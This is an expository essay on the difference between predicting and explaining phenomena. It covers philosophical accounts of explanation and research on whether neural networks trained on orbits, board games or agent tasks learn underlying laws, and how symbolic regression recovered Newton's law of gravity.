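# Whether AI systems can build explanations, and what explaining an AI system requires

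## Predicting a phenomenon and explaining it

Predicting a phenomenon means correctly stating what observers will see, while explaining it means stating what causes it. Scientists usually want both and often get them together, but a person or a machine can predict a phenomenon without explaining it. Planetary astronomy is the usual example, because the prediction came almost eighty years before the explanation.

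In 1609 Johannes Kepler published *Astronomia Nova*, which contains the first two of his laws of planetary motion. Every planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. His third law, published in 1619, is T² = k·a³, where T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, a is half the long axis of its orbit, and k is a constant. These laws gave accurate predictions, and NASA describes them as still in use. But they don't explain what keeps Mars on an ellipse, and the value of k comes from measurements.

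In 1687 Isaac Newton published *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*. Its central claim is that any two masses attract each other with a force F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this force yields Kepler's ellipses. It also yields his third law, which is easiest to derive for a circular orbit. A planet on a circle of radius a with period T needs an acceleration toward the centre of 4π²a/T². The Sun's gravity supplies GM/a², where M is the Sun's mass. Setting the two equal gives T² = (4π²/GM)·a³, so Kepler's k is 4π²/GM. We can use this formula to calculate that if the Sun had twice its mass and the Earth kept an orbit of the same size, the year would last about 258 days, which we could not work out from Kepler's laws alone. The same force also accounts for the tides, the paths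 of comets and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Because the planets also pull on one another, their orbits are not quite the ellipses Kepler described.

A predictive model is one that people judge only by how well its outputs match unseen data. An explanatory model specifies what produces a phenomenon, and so implies what would happen if conditions changed. Whether a model seems explanatory can depend on what it is compared with. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, treats Kepler's work as explanatory and contrasts it with that of Carl Friedrich Gauss. In 1801 Gauss predicted where the asteroid Ceres would reappear by adjusting the six numbers that describe an orbit to fit 22 sightings. Kepler's laws look like an explanation when compared with Gauss's fit, but like a description when compared with Newton's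 force. Newton in turn left open how gravitation works, which Einstein's general relativity later addressed.

### What philosophers have asked of an explanation

The modern debate starts with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who proposed in 1948 that to explain something is to derive it from laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they required that a statement of the phenomenon follow logically from the premises, that the premises be true, and that at least one premise be a law of nature without which the derivation fails. For example, we can calculate Mars's future position from Newton's laws, the relevant masses, and the planet's present position and velocity. This calculation meets all three conditions and shows that the outcome was to be expected.

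Some derivations also meet these conditions but explain nothing. A flagpole of height h, with the Sun at an angle θ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length s = h/tan θ. Rearranging the equation gives h = s·tan θ, which derives the pole's height from its shadow. Both derivations are valid and use the same law of light, but only the first explains anything, because the shadow is not the reason for the pole's height. An astronomer can also derive the position of Mars from Kepler's ellipse as well as from Newton's laws, so the conditions do little to distinguish the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar criticism of the ideal gas law, which describes how gases behave when heated but not why.

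A natural fix is to require that an explanation identify causes. Wesley Salmon held in 1984 that to explain an event is to trace the physical processes and interactions that led to it. His test for a real causal process was whether it can carry a mark. A scratch on a rolling billiard ball travels with the ball, while a distortion at one spot in a moving shadow disappears as soon as the interference stops. But a cue ball that strikes another ball carries both momentum and a smudge of chalk from the cue, and only the momentum affects where the second ball goes. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that Salmon's theory can't distinguish the momentum from the chalk, and Salmon later conceded that causal processes alone don't settle what is relevant. Salmon's theory, read literally, also implies that Newton's theory of gravity explains nothing, because Newtonian gravity acts across empty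 space with no process in between.

Carl Craver and other "new mechanists" kept the focus on causes but turned from colliding balls to living things, where strict laws are scarce. They hold that an explanation shows how the parts of a system produce its behaviour through what they do and how they are arranged. A nerve impulse, for example, depends on channels in the cell membrane, the ions on either side of it, and the order in which the channels open and close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) reviews the continuing dispute over how much of this detail an explanation must include. Craver regards the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch, because it gave the channels a role without describing the molecular machinery that opens them. His critics answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. For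 example, smoking makes a difference to most cases of lung cancer, while any single carcinogen in the smoke accounts for only some of them.

On James Woodward's 2003 account, one quantity causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a deliberate change to one variable that can affect the other only through the first. Halving the cue ball's speed would change how the second ball rolls, but wiping off the chalk would not, so the account counts the speed as a cause but not the chalk. An explanation is whatever lets people answer such what-if questions, and it is deeper the more of them it lets people answer about the thing being explained. Galileo's law v = gt gives the speed of a falling body after t seconds. Newton's law is deeper because it also gives the speed for a heavier Earth or a much higher starting point. Applying to more systems does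 not by itself make an explanation deeper. Galileo's law combined with Boyle's law about gases applies to more systems than either law alone, but it doesn't help people answer any more what-if questions about the pressure of a gas than Boyle's law does.

Woodward's critics ask which interventions count as "possible", given that nobody can double the mass of the Sun, and what makes a claim about an intervention true if nobody ever performs it. Woodward answers the second question by saying that an ordinary deeper theory is enough to ground the claim. For example, a bottle would fall if dropped because of gravity, and he thinks no further metaphysics is needed. That answer seems sufficient for judging models, and the definition of an explanatory model above draws more on Woodward's work than on anyone else's.

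Philip Kitcher tried to give an account of explanation that didn't assume causes from the start. On his view, science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument, as Newton did when he brought falling bodies and planets under one theory. This handles the flagpole case. People already account for the sizes of poles, mountains and stars by how each came to be, so deriving sizes from shadows would add a second pattern but no new conclusions. Barnes objected in 1992 that Newton's mechanics allows derivations backwards in time as well as forwards. An astronomer can derive tonight's positions of the planets from their positions a century from now, using the same laws and the same kind of premises as a forward prediction. The two derivations are equally unified, yet the future positions do not explain the present ones. A defender could accept that physics has no preferred direction,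 but Kitcher wanted to recover ordinary judgments about cause and effect, and his account does not recover them in this case.

The physicist David Deutsch, in *A new way to explain explanation*, instead judges an explanation by how easily its details could be changed. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year when her daughter Persephone must return to the underworld. The myth is testable, since it implies winter everywhere at once, and a trip to Australia would refute it. The Greeks could then have patched it by saying that Demeter drives the warmth out of her surroundings and into the other hemisphere. A different god or quarrel would have explained winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to adjust, because each detail is needed to explain the seasons. If both hemispheres had turned out to have the same seasons, no small change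 to the theory could have accounted for it. By the same standard, a forecast that a statistical trend will continue is not an explanation if it gives no account of the trend's cause.

Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, treats an explanation as bad if it could easily be adapted to account for anything. The weak point of this criterion is the word "easily". Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, observes that any explanation can be turned into any other with enough additions and deletions. How hard an explanation is to vary therefore depends on which variants one allows. Deutsch says that he needs no precise criteria for his purpose, but anyone who wants to score an explanation does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) attempts to provide them with a formula that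 weighs accuracy against complexity.

None of these accounts has won general acceptance, but they agree that a correct prediction is not enough to explain a phenomenon, as the flagpole example shows.

### What a neural network is and what it optimises

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. In symbols, h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W and b hold the weights, f is the fixed operation and h is the outgoing list. Training adjusts the weights, which determine what the network computes. The values in h are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for each input, so two different photographs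 produce different activations with the same weights.

Training usually begins with random weights. The training program runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a single number for how far the outputs are from the targets. It then works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats. Habaraduwa traces this method directly back to Gauss, who had six free numbers where networks have billions. A suitably built network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This flexibility makes networks useful, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence that the network computes its answer the way nature does. Deutsch's standard seems to count against networks here, since a form that can fit anything is the easiest kind to vary. However, Elton notes that beyond a certain size, extra parameters often improve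 predictions on new data from the same source, so this flexibility need not hurt prediction.

In supervised learning, people provide the targets, for instance by labelling photographs. Unsupervised learning is learning from data without human labels, and in the broad sense it includes self-supervised training, where the targets come from the data themselves. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This value is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average much more. Other unsupervised objectives measure how well a network rebuilds an image from a compressed version or predicts the next frame of a video.

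All of these objectives measure agreement with data and take no account of causes. Suppose a network learns to predict a planet's position tomorrow from its past positions, and its loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. One setting of the weights might amount to Newton's law, and another to a patchwork of fitted curves. If both make the same predictions on the data, they have the same loss, and the objective gives no reason to prefer Newton's law.

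The training objective does not rule out the first possibility either, since learning a compact law might be the easiest way to reach a low loss. Habaraduwa cites an argument by Piantadosi that the learned parameters of such models deserve to count as scientific theories, but disagrees, arguing that nothing in the training forces a network to form the representations people would expect. Because the objective alone does not determine which possibility holds, researchers have to look at trained networks. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites one experiment in which networks forecast orbits accurately without acquiring Newton's mechanics.

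### Explaining the world and explaining the model

People who train a network to predict a phenomenon they cannot explain end up with two things they cannot explain, the phenomenon and the network. Such a network is a black box, a system whose outputs people can observe without understanding how it produces them. Explaining why the network gives a particular output is different from explaining why the phenomenon happens, and a good explanation of one may not explain the other.

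Models of gene activity show how different predicting a phenomenon can be from explaining it. Geneformer and scGPT are large networks that learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists want to know which genes regulate others by switching them on or off. Posner and colleagues describe a systematic study of the networks' attention patterns, which govern how strongly one part of the input influences the processing of another. The study found computations linking genes that tend to be active together, a pattern called co-expression. This finding may explain the networks well, but it does not explain gene regulation, because two genes can be active together when a third controls both. A separate study found that such models did no better than simpler methods at predicting what happens when experimenters disturb a gene.

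A network can also help a scientist explain a phenomenon while its own workings remain unexplained. If a network's forecasts led a biologist to suspect one gene, and she silenced it in the laboratory and saw a dozen others shut down, she would have learned something about gene regulation from her experiment. But she would understand the network no better than before.

Posner and colleagues conclude that research of the first kind interprets "the *model*, not the *world*", and that the bottleneck is that models often fail to acquire the mechanisms. The gene results support this for the models tested. But their review also describes protein models whose internal features match binding sites and structural motifs, so the general claim looks too strong. However, biologists already knew what a binding site was, and it is easier to recognise a familiar concept inside a network than to learn a new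 one from it.

A network is much easier to experiment on than the Sun, because anyone with access to the weights can change an activation, run the network again and see what happens. Many of Woodward's what-if questions can therefore be answered easily by experiment. Craver's question about detail is much harder to answer for a network. The full list of weights specifies the computation completely, but nobody can understand it by reading it, so researchers have proposed standards for what a useful explanation of a network may leave out. Part of the answer must depend on who is asking. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and that the context determines the alternatives. An engineer may want to know why a loan-scoring network rejects more applicants than it did before its last update, while an applicant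 wants to know why it rejected her and accepted her neighbour.

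## Whether networks trained only to predict learn the law behind the data

In the orbit experiment that Posner and colleagues cite, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested whether learning to predict orbits, as Kepler did, is enough for a network to arrive at Newton's law of gravity. The network predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly but failed to work out the forces on them. The researchers chose orbits because physicists already know the right law, so they could check the network against it.

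### From positions to forces

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded each system as a list of positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They sorted every coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, which turned the positions into tokens, like the words in a text. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the resulting 20 billion tokens. It had 109 million weights and was trained to predict the next position from the earlier ones, without ever receiving a mass, a velocity or a force.

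On solar systems outside its training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the quantity predicted (an R² above 0.9999). Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from repeating the last known position.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a new task with much less data. The task was to output the force on a planet at each moment, which by Newton's law is G·m₁·m₂/r². A network that already relied on masses and distances should have needed little new data. They first supplied the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our eight planets, and the network's predictions at the other points were inaccurate. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about ten thousand simulated systems. They took five random samples of its predictions and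 ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on each. The search returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance.

To check the method, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that predicts a force from the two most similar cases in its data. The same search found Newton's law in that program's predictions all five times.

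Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This goes further than the evidence, because a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If its predicted forces followed a complicated function that no short formula fits, a search on five samples could easily return five bad formulas. The simple program also had an easier task than the network, because only the program received the masses. But the network's fine-tuning data included two true force values from every test system. Only the distance changes within a system, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance, and it still missed the inverse-square law.

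Nothing in the training data favored Newton's laws over Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every simulated orbit was an exact ellipse, and Kepler's laws would have predicted the positions as well as Newton's. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and the forces it predicted were no better. But two bodies that attract only each other also follow exact ellipses, so this data didn't favor Newton's laws either.

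Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also received 450 positions of a planet with ten force values and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of their answers were poor. Models have improved so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on masses, velocities and positions, so Vafa and colleagues also built a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. When a network is given a few examples of a new task, many functions fit them equally well. The network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some kinds of function rather than others. The probe measures whether the network tends to learn functions of the true state of the system, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. Unlike most probes, it doesn't use the network's activations.

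The researchers invent many small tasks. For each one they give every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and record its predictions for other inputs. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m_D(x) be the network's prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The probe produces two scores, averaged over datasets and over pairs of inputs x and x′:

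R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs alike when they lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it treats them differently when they lead to different states.

Here is an invented example. A counter starts on the first square of a track with two squares, and each move takes it right (R), takes it left (L) or leaves it where it is (S). The sequences S and RL end on square 1, and the sequences R and RLR end on square 2. Task A labels square 1 with a 1 and square 2 with a 0, and task B does the reverse. Suppose that the fine-tuned network makes these predictions:

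| | S (square 1) | RL (square 1) | R (square 2) | RLR (square 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Task B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two pairs of sequences end on the same square, which makes four comparisons over the two tasks. The predictions differ only for R and RLR in task A, so R-IB is 3/4 = 0.75. Four pairs end on different squares, which makes eight comparisons. The predictions match for two of these pairs in task A and all four in task B, so D-IB is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. The test needs D-IB as well as R-IB because giving every sequence the same label, as the network did in task B, doesn't lower R-IB.

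With random labels, two different states often get the same label by chance, so even a perfect learner would score below 1 on the raw D-IB. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get.

Orbits have a continuous range of states, so the researchers used a graded version of the test. They fine-tuned the network on 100 tasks whose answers were simple functions of the masses, velocities and positions, and compared it with a model that had those quantities as inputs. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

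### Boards that the networks merged

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on longer tracks, with up to five squares, and on the board game Othello. They tested five types of network, all trained to predict the next move.

On the track with five squares, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Its higher scores make sense, because a running summary is a natural way to track a counter. Scores generally fell as the track got longer.

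In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The networks were trained only on lists of moves from a collection of 20 million games. Their top predictions were legal more than 99% of the time, but the transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks, so by this measure training on Othello did not help.

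The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by which moves they allow. To check, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, and the other four networks also scored higher when they differed. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board. Its reconstructions often had some squares wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

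If a network's only task is to predict a legal next move, merging boards that allow the same moves doesn't make its predictions worse. But it loses information about the game, because two such boards may allow different moves a turn later, and a different player may be ahead in each.

Another result in the same paper is more favourable to the networks. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Training on moves must have taught it something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores tended to do better on tasks like this one, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 across tasks, and they compared only a few networks.

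### Reading a board and using it

Earlier work on Othello had suggested that networks do learn the state of the board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, on lists of legal moves. They then trained probes, which are simple models that read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, had error rates above 20% when classifying squares as black, white or empty. More flexible probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were over 99% accurate when trained to identify "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven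 language models and reported accuracies of up to 99%.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the board. The moves fully determine the board, so a flexible enough probe could work it out from activations that only record the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about Li's original probes. It applies less to linear probes, which can compute little on their own, but the rest of the network may still not use the information they read.

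Both teams therefore also edited the activations so that a probe would decode a different board. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. This is much better evidence than probing alone that the model uses its representation of the board, although such edits also have limits.

Singh and colleagues studied how the network computes the legal moves from the board. In one layer, the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons closely matched short rules about the discs on a few squares. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered the probability of the move that rule makes legal. The drop was nearly twice as large as in positions where a different rule made the same move legal. But the probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in only about 6% of cases, so other parts of the network must contribute.

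These findings are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses something like a board to predict moves, while the inductive bias probe measures what networks do when they learn a new task. A network could use a board to find legal moves and still not rely on it when learning an unrelated labelling from a hundred examples.

### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the physics

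The question of whether a network uses the information it holds also applies to the orbit network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the network contained information about the forces and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size, but kept its weights fixed and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's computation accounted for much of the probe's accuracy. After they fine-tuned the whole network on forces, its own predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true forces.

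When they compared the network before and after fine-tuning, they found that its record of speed and distance had weakened but its record of mass had not. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system, which has only one star. But it can't explain the five strange formulas, because the simulated systems behind them had stars of between half and five times the Sun's mass.

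The probe's forces also rose and fell with the true forces only approximately, and they did not closely follow the inverse-square law. Their average error was about 25%, the error for Uranus was about 70%, and the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus.

Internò and colleagues show that poor results after fine-tuning don't prove that the information was missing beforehand. They also show that good results can mislead, because fine-tuning can teach a network information it didn't already contain. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks had predicted badly and linear probes found almost nothing, but fine-tuning then taught them to estimate energy with a correlation of 0.71.

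Vafa and colleagues could reply that their probe tests a network's inductive bias, not what the network stores. If a network discards distances while learning about forces, it lacks the bias they were looking for. This is a fair defence of the probe, but it means the probe can't establish what the network learned from prediction.

### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed and trace the failure to its design, beginning with the bins. The network starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data that neighbouring bins stand for neighbouring places. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear reading of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances,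 let alone forces. This explanation must be incomplete, because the network forecast positions accurately and Internò and colleagues could read forces well from the deeper layers of a similar one. But entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the need to learn the map.

When a network predicts positions as ordinary numbers, small errors build up over a long forecast because the network has to use its own predictions as inputs. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the forecast planets often crashed into the star or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to tolerate small errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers forecast better than networks that used bins at every amount of data they tried.

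Even then, what the network learned depended on its context, the number of past positions it could see. With a context of 100, it learned something like Kepler's description. Linear probes recovered the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of two, it learned something like Newton's description, and the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the parameters of the ellipse.

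We can see from Newton's laws why two positions are enough. If r is the planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt a short time step, then

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a·Δt²

A network given only the last two positions has to compute the final term itself. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Any network that predicts well from two positions must therefore compute something close to the force. This makes the readable forces less surprising, because the researchers had built part of Newton's theory into the context length. But the network still had to learn from data how the acceleration changes with distance, because the researchers did not supply the inverse-square law.

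The network that learned Kepler's ellipse predicted better than the one that learned Newton's law. Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave lower errors, and they attribute this to noise. A small error in one position hardly affects a curve through a hundred positions, but it carries directly into a forecast from two. If engineers had trained both networks and kept the one with the more accurate forecasts, they would have discarded the one that learned the law. A training objective that measures only prediction can therefore favour a description over a law, as it did here.

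The ellipse still has value. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Kepler came to understand the orbits better when he derived Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions from one compact geometric model. But the network that represents forces should be able to answer some what-if questions that the one that fits an ellipse can't. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, the network with forces, which has a short context, would need only two positions after the collision to predict that path. The other would still be fitting an ellipse to positions from before the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks with forces would cope better in unfamiliar conditions. Neither network could have learned how the force depends on the mass of the star, since that mass never changed.

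Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and added physics to the training instead. They gave a transformer of about the same size the extra task of predicting each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit (the modern form of Kepler's law of equal areas). Over five training runs, the average squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14, with distances measured in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. However, a network whose extra task involved a quantity that is not constant did better in two of the five runs, so the benefit may not come entirely from the physics.

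Their results also show that a more accurate network can follow physical law less closely. Among networks that worked with positions relative to the star, adding a component that compares the bodies pair by pair cut the error from 0.20 to 0.06, but the angular momentum of the forecast orbits drifted more, by 0.61 on their scale against 0.45. Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, scoring the direction of each force from 1 for exactly right to −1 for exactly opposite. The plain network averaged 0.34 after fine-tuning and their best version 0.54, in a single training run, so even the best version's forces remained far from Newton's.

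### Agents that must contain a model

None of these networks had to act. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" remains an ambiguous term. Vafa and colleagues use it to mean a mapping from inputs to states, such as board positions, while Richens and colleagues use it to mean the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

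They assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state, and its choices involve no randomness. It receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, possibly with several alternatives. On every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Under these conditions, anyone who can watch the agent's choices can calculate each probability P with an error of at most

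√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.011 when n is 5,001. Better agents and longer goals both make the recovered table more accurate.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever turns on a green light with some unknown probability. The agent must pull it 100 times, but first it presses one of two buttons. If it presses A, it succeeds when the light comes on at most k times, and if it presses B, it succeeds when the light comes on more than k times. A competent agent presses B when k is low and A when k is high. If it switches at about k = 30, the probability must be about 0.3. An observer who repeats this for every state and action can fill in the whole table of probabilities without looking inside the agent.

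The argument depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals with its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The other assumptions matter less. In a small simulated environment, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate tables even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. Its proof also requires agents to be competent at far fewer goals.

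Such a table is explanatory to some degree. It gives the consequences of each action in each state, so it can be used to predict the effects of interventions that the agent can make, which Kepler's laws cannot. But it does not explain why the probabilities are what they are, and it implies nothing about an environment with different rules. The theorem shows that the agent's choices encode the table but, as Richens and colleagues state, it does not show that the agent uses the table to plan.

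They point out another gap, which is that an agent may not need to learn what causes what within its environment. Suppose that pressing a button makes a lamp light up and a buzzer sound at the same moment. An agent that knows they always come on together can achieve every goal involving the two, without knowing whether the button sets off both or the lamp sets off the buzzer. If someone then removes the bulb, the agent needs to know which is true to predict whether the buzzer will sound. Richens and Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent does have to learn such causal relations to keep succeeding across a large enough range of changes to its environment.

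## Systems that state a law

The networks in the previous section stored what they had learned in their weights, so researchers needed probes, edits and further training to find out what it was. Other systems output a law as a formula, a sentence or a short program. The law may be wrong, but it is a definite claim that people can read and test.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for the form of a law as well as its constants. Vafa and colleagues ran it on their network's predicted forces. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts BACON, a program by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others, as an early example of symbolic regression. BACON looked for constant products, ratios and differences of the measured quantities.

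We can follow the idea by hand with Kepler's third law. Let a be a planet's average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, and T the time it takes to orbit, in years. Mercury has a = 0.387 and T = 0.241, and Jupiter has a = 5.20 and T = 11.86. The ratio T/a rises from 0.62 for Mercury to 2.28 for Jupiter, while T/a² falls from 1.61 to 0.44. Since one rises as the other falls, we try multiplying them. The product, T²/a³, is 1.00 for both planets, as Kepler's law predicts.

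Modern programs try far more combinations. With M symbols to choose from (variables, constants and operations), there are up to M^L strings of length L, so ten symbols can form up to ten trillion strings of length 13. Many programs therefore imitate evolution. They start with random formulas, adjust the constants in each to fit the data, keep the better ones, change or recombine parts of them, and repeat.

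Fit alone can't pick the winner, because a longer formula can almost always fit a little better, if only by fitting the noise. The program PySR therefore compares each candidate with the next simpler one and divides the drop in error by the added complexity. Suppose that a search for the law of gravity returns these three candidates (the errors are invented):

| Formula | Symbols | Error | Score |
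|---|---|---|---|
| c/r | 3 | 0.500 | |
| c·m₁·m₂/(r·r) | 9 | 0.020 | 0.480/6 = 0.08 |
| c·m₁·m₂/(r·r) + d/r | 13 | 0.019 | 0.001/4 = 0.00025 |

The longest formula fits best, but the middle one has a much higher score. Preferring short formulas is an assumption about nature, and which formulas are short depends on the symbols available. A law that is short when written with sines may be very long without them.

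### Newton's law from solar-system data

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used PySR to recover Newton's law of gravity from the motions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Searching for a formula directly on this data would have taken far too long, partly because the masses were also unknown. They instead trained a neural network to compute the forces, which is fast, and then searched for a formula that reproduces the network's output.

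The data came from NASA's HORIZONS system and gave positions and velocities every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013. Lemos and colleagues call these observations, but HORIZONS computes its positions from gravitational models that astronomers have fitted to observations. The data were therefore cleaner than telescope readings and already depended partly on Newton's law.

The first stage used a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and joins every pair with a line. Each body has one adjustable number. For each of the 465 pairs, a small neural network takes the two numbers and the displacement between the bodies, and outputs a vector. To predict a body's acceleration, the program adds up the vectors that act on it and divides the sum by its number. Training adjusts the small network and the bodies' numbers together until the predictions match the data. The program is not given the forces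 or the masses, but because acceleration is force divided by mass, the vectors come to represent forces and the numbers come to represent masses. After training, the numbers differed from the true masses by 9.1% on average.

In the second stage, Lemos and colleagues took 500 inputs and outputs of the small network and let PySR search for a formula, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It tested over a hundred million. The one with the highest score was

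F = −G·M₁·M₂·**r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement and r its length. This is Newton's inverse-square law. They then put the formula in the place of the small network and fitted the masses again, and the average error fell to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as the small moon Phoebe. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so only its pull on other bodies reveals it.

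The formula also forecast the planets' motion better than the network it came from, whose predictions began to drift off course after several months. With the refitted masses, the formula did as well over three years as Newton's law with the true masses. Lemos and colleagues add that the formula should hold for galaxies too, while the network is accurate only for inputs like those it was trained on.

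These results depended on knowledge the researchers had built into the system. It calculated each body's acceleration by dividing the force on the body by the body's number, which is Newton's second law. The two force vectors for each pair of bodies were made equal and opposite, which is his third law. The network received only displacements, so it could not treat any location as special, and random rotations of the data taught it not to treat any direction as special. The researchers also chose coordinates and logarithmic scales that suit a force acting along the line between two bodies. The system still had to find how the force depends on distance and on the two masses. That is much less than Newton did, but the orbit transformer, which had none of this help, did not find even that.

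Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs such prior knowledge, and argue that no discovery is possible without some assumptions. That seems right, but the requirement limits where the method is useful. They knew which part of the network to turn into a formula because they had designed that part to act as a force. In a field with no counterpart to Newton's second law, nobody would know which part to choose.

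### A hypothesis in words

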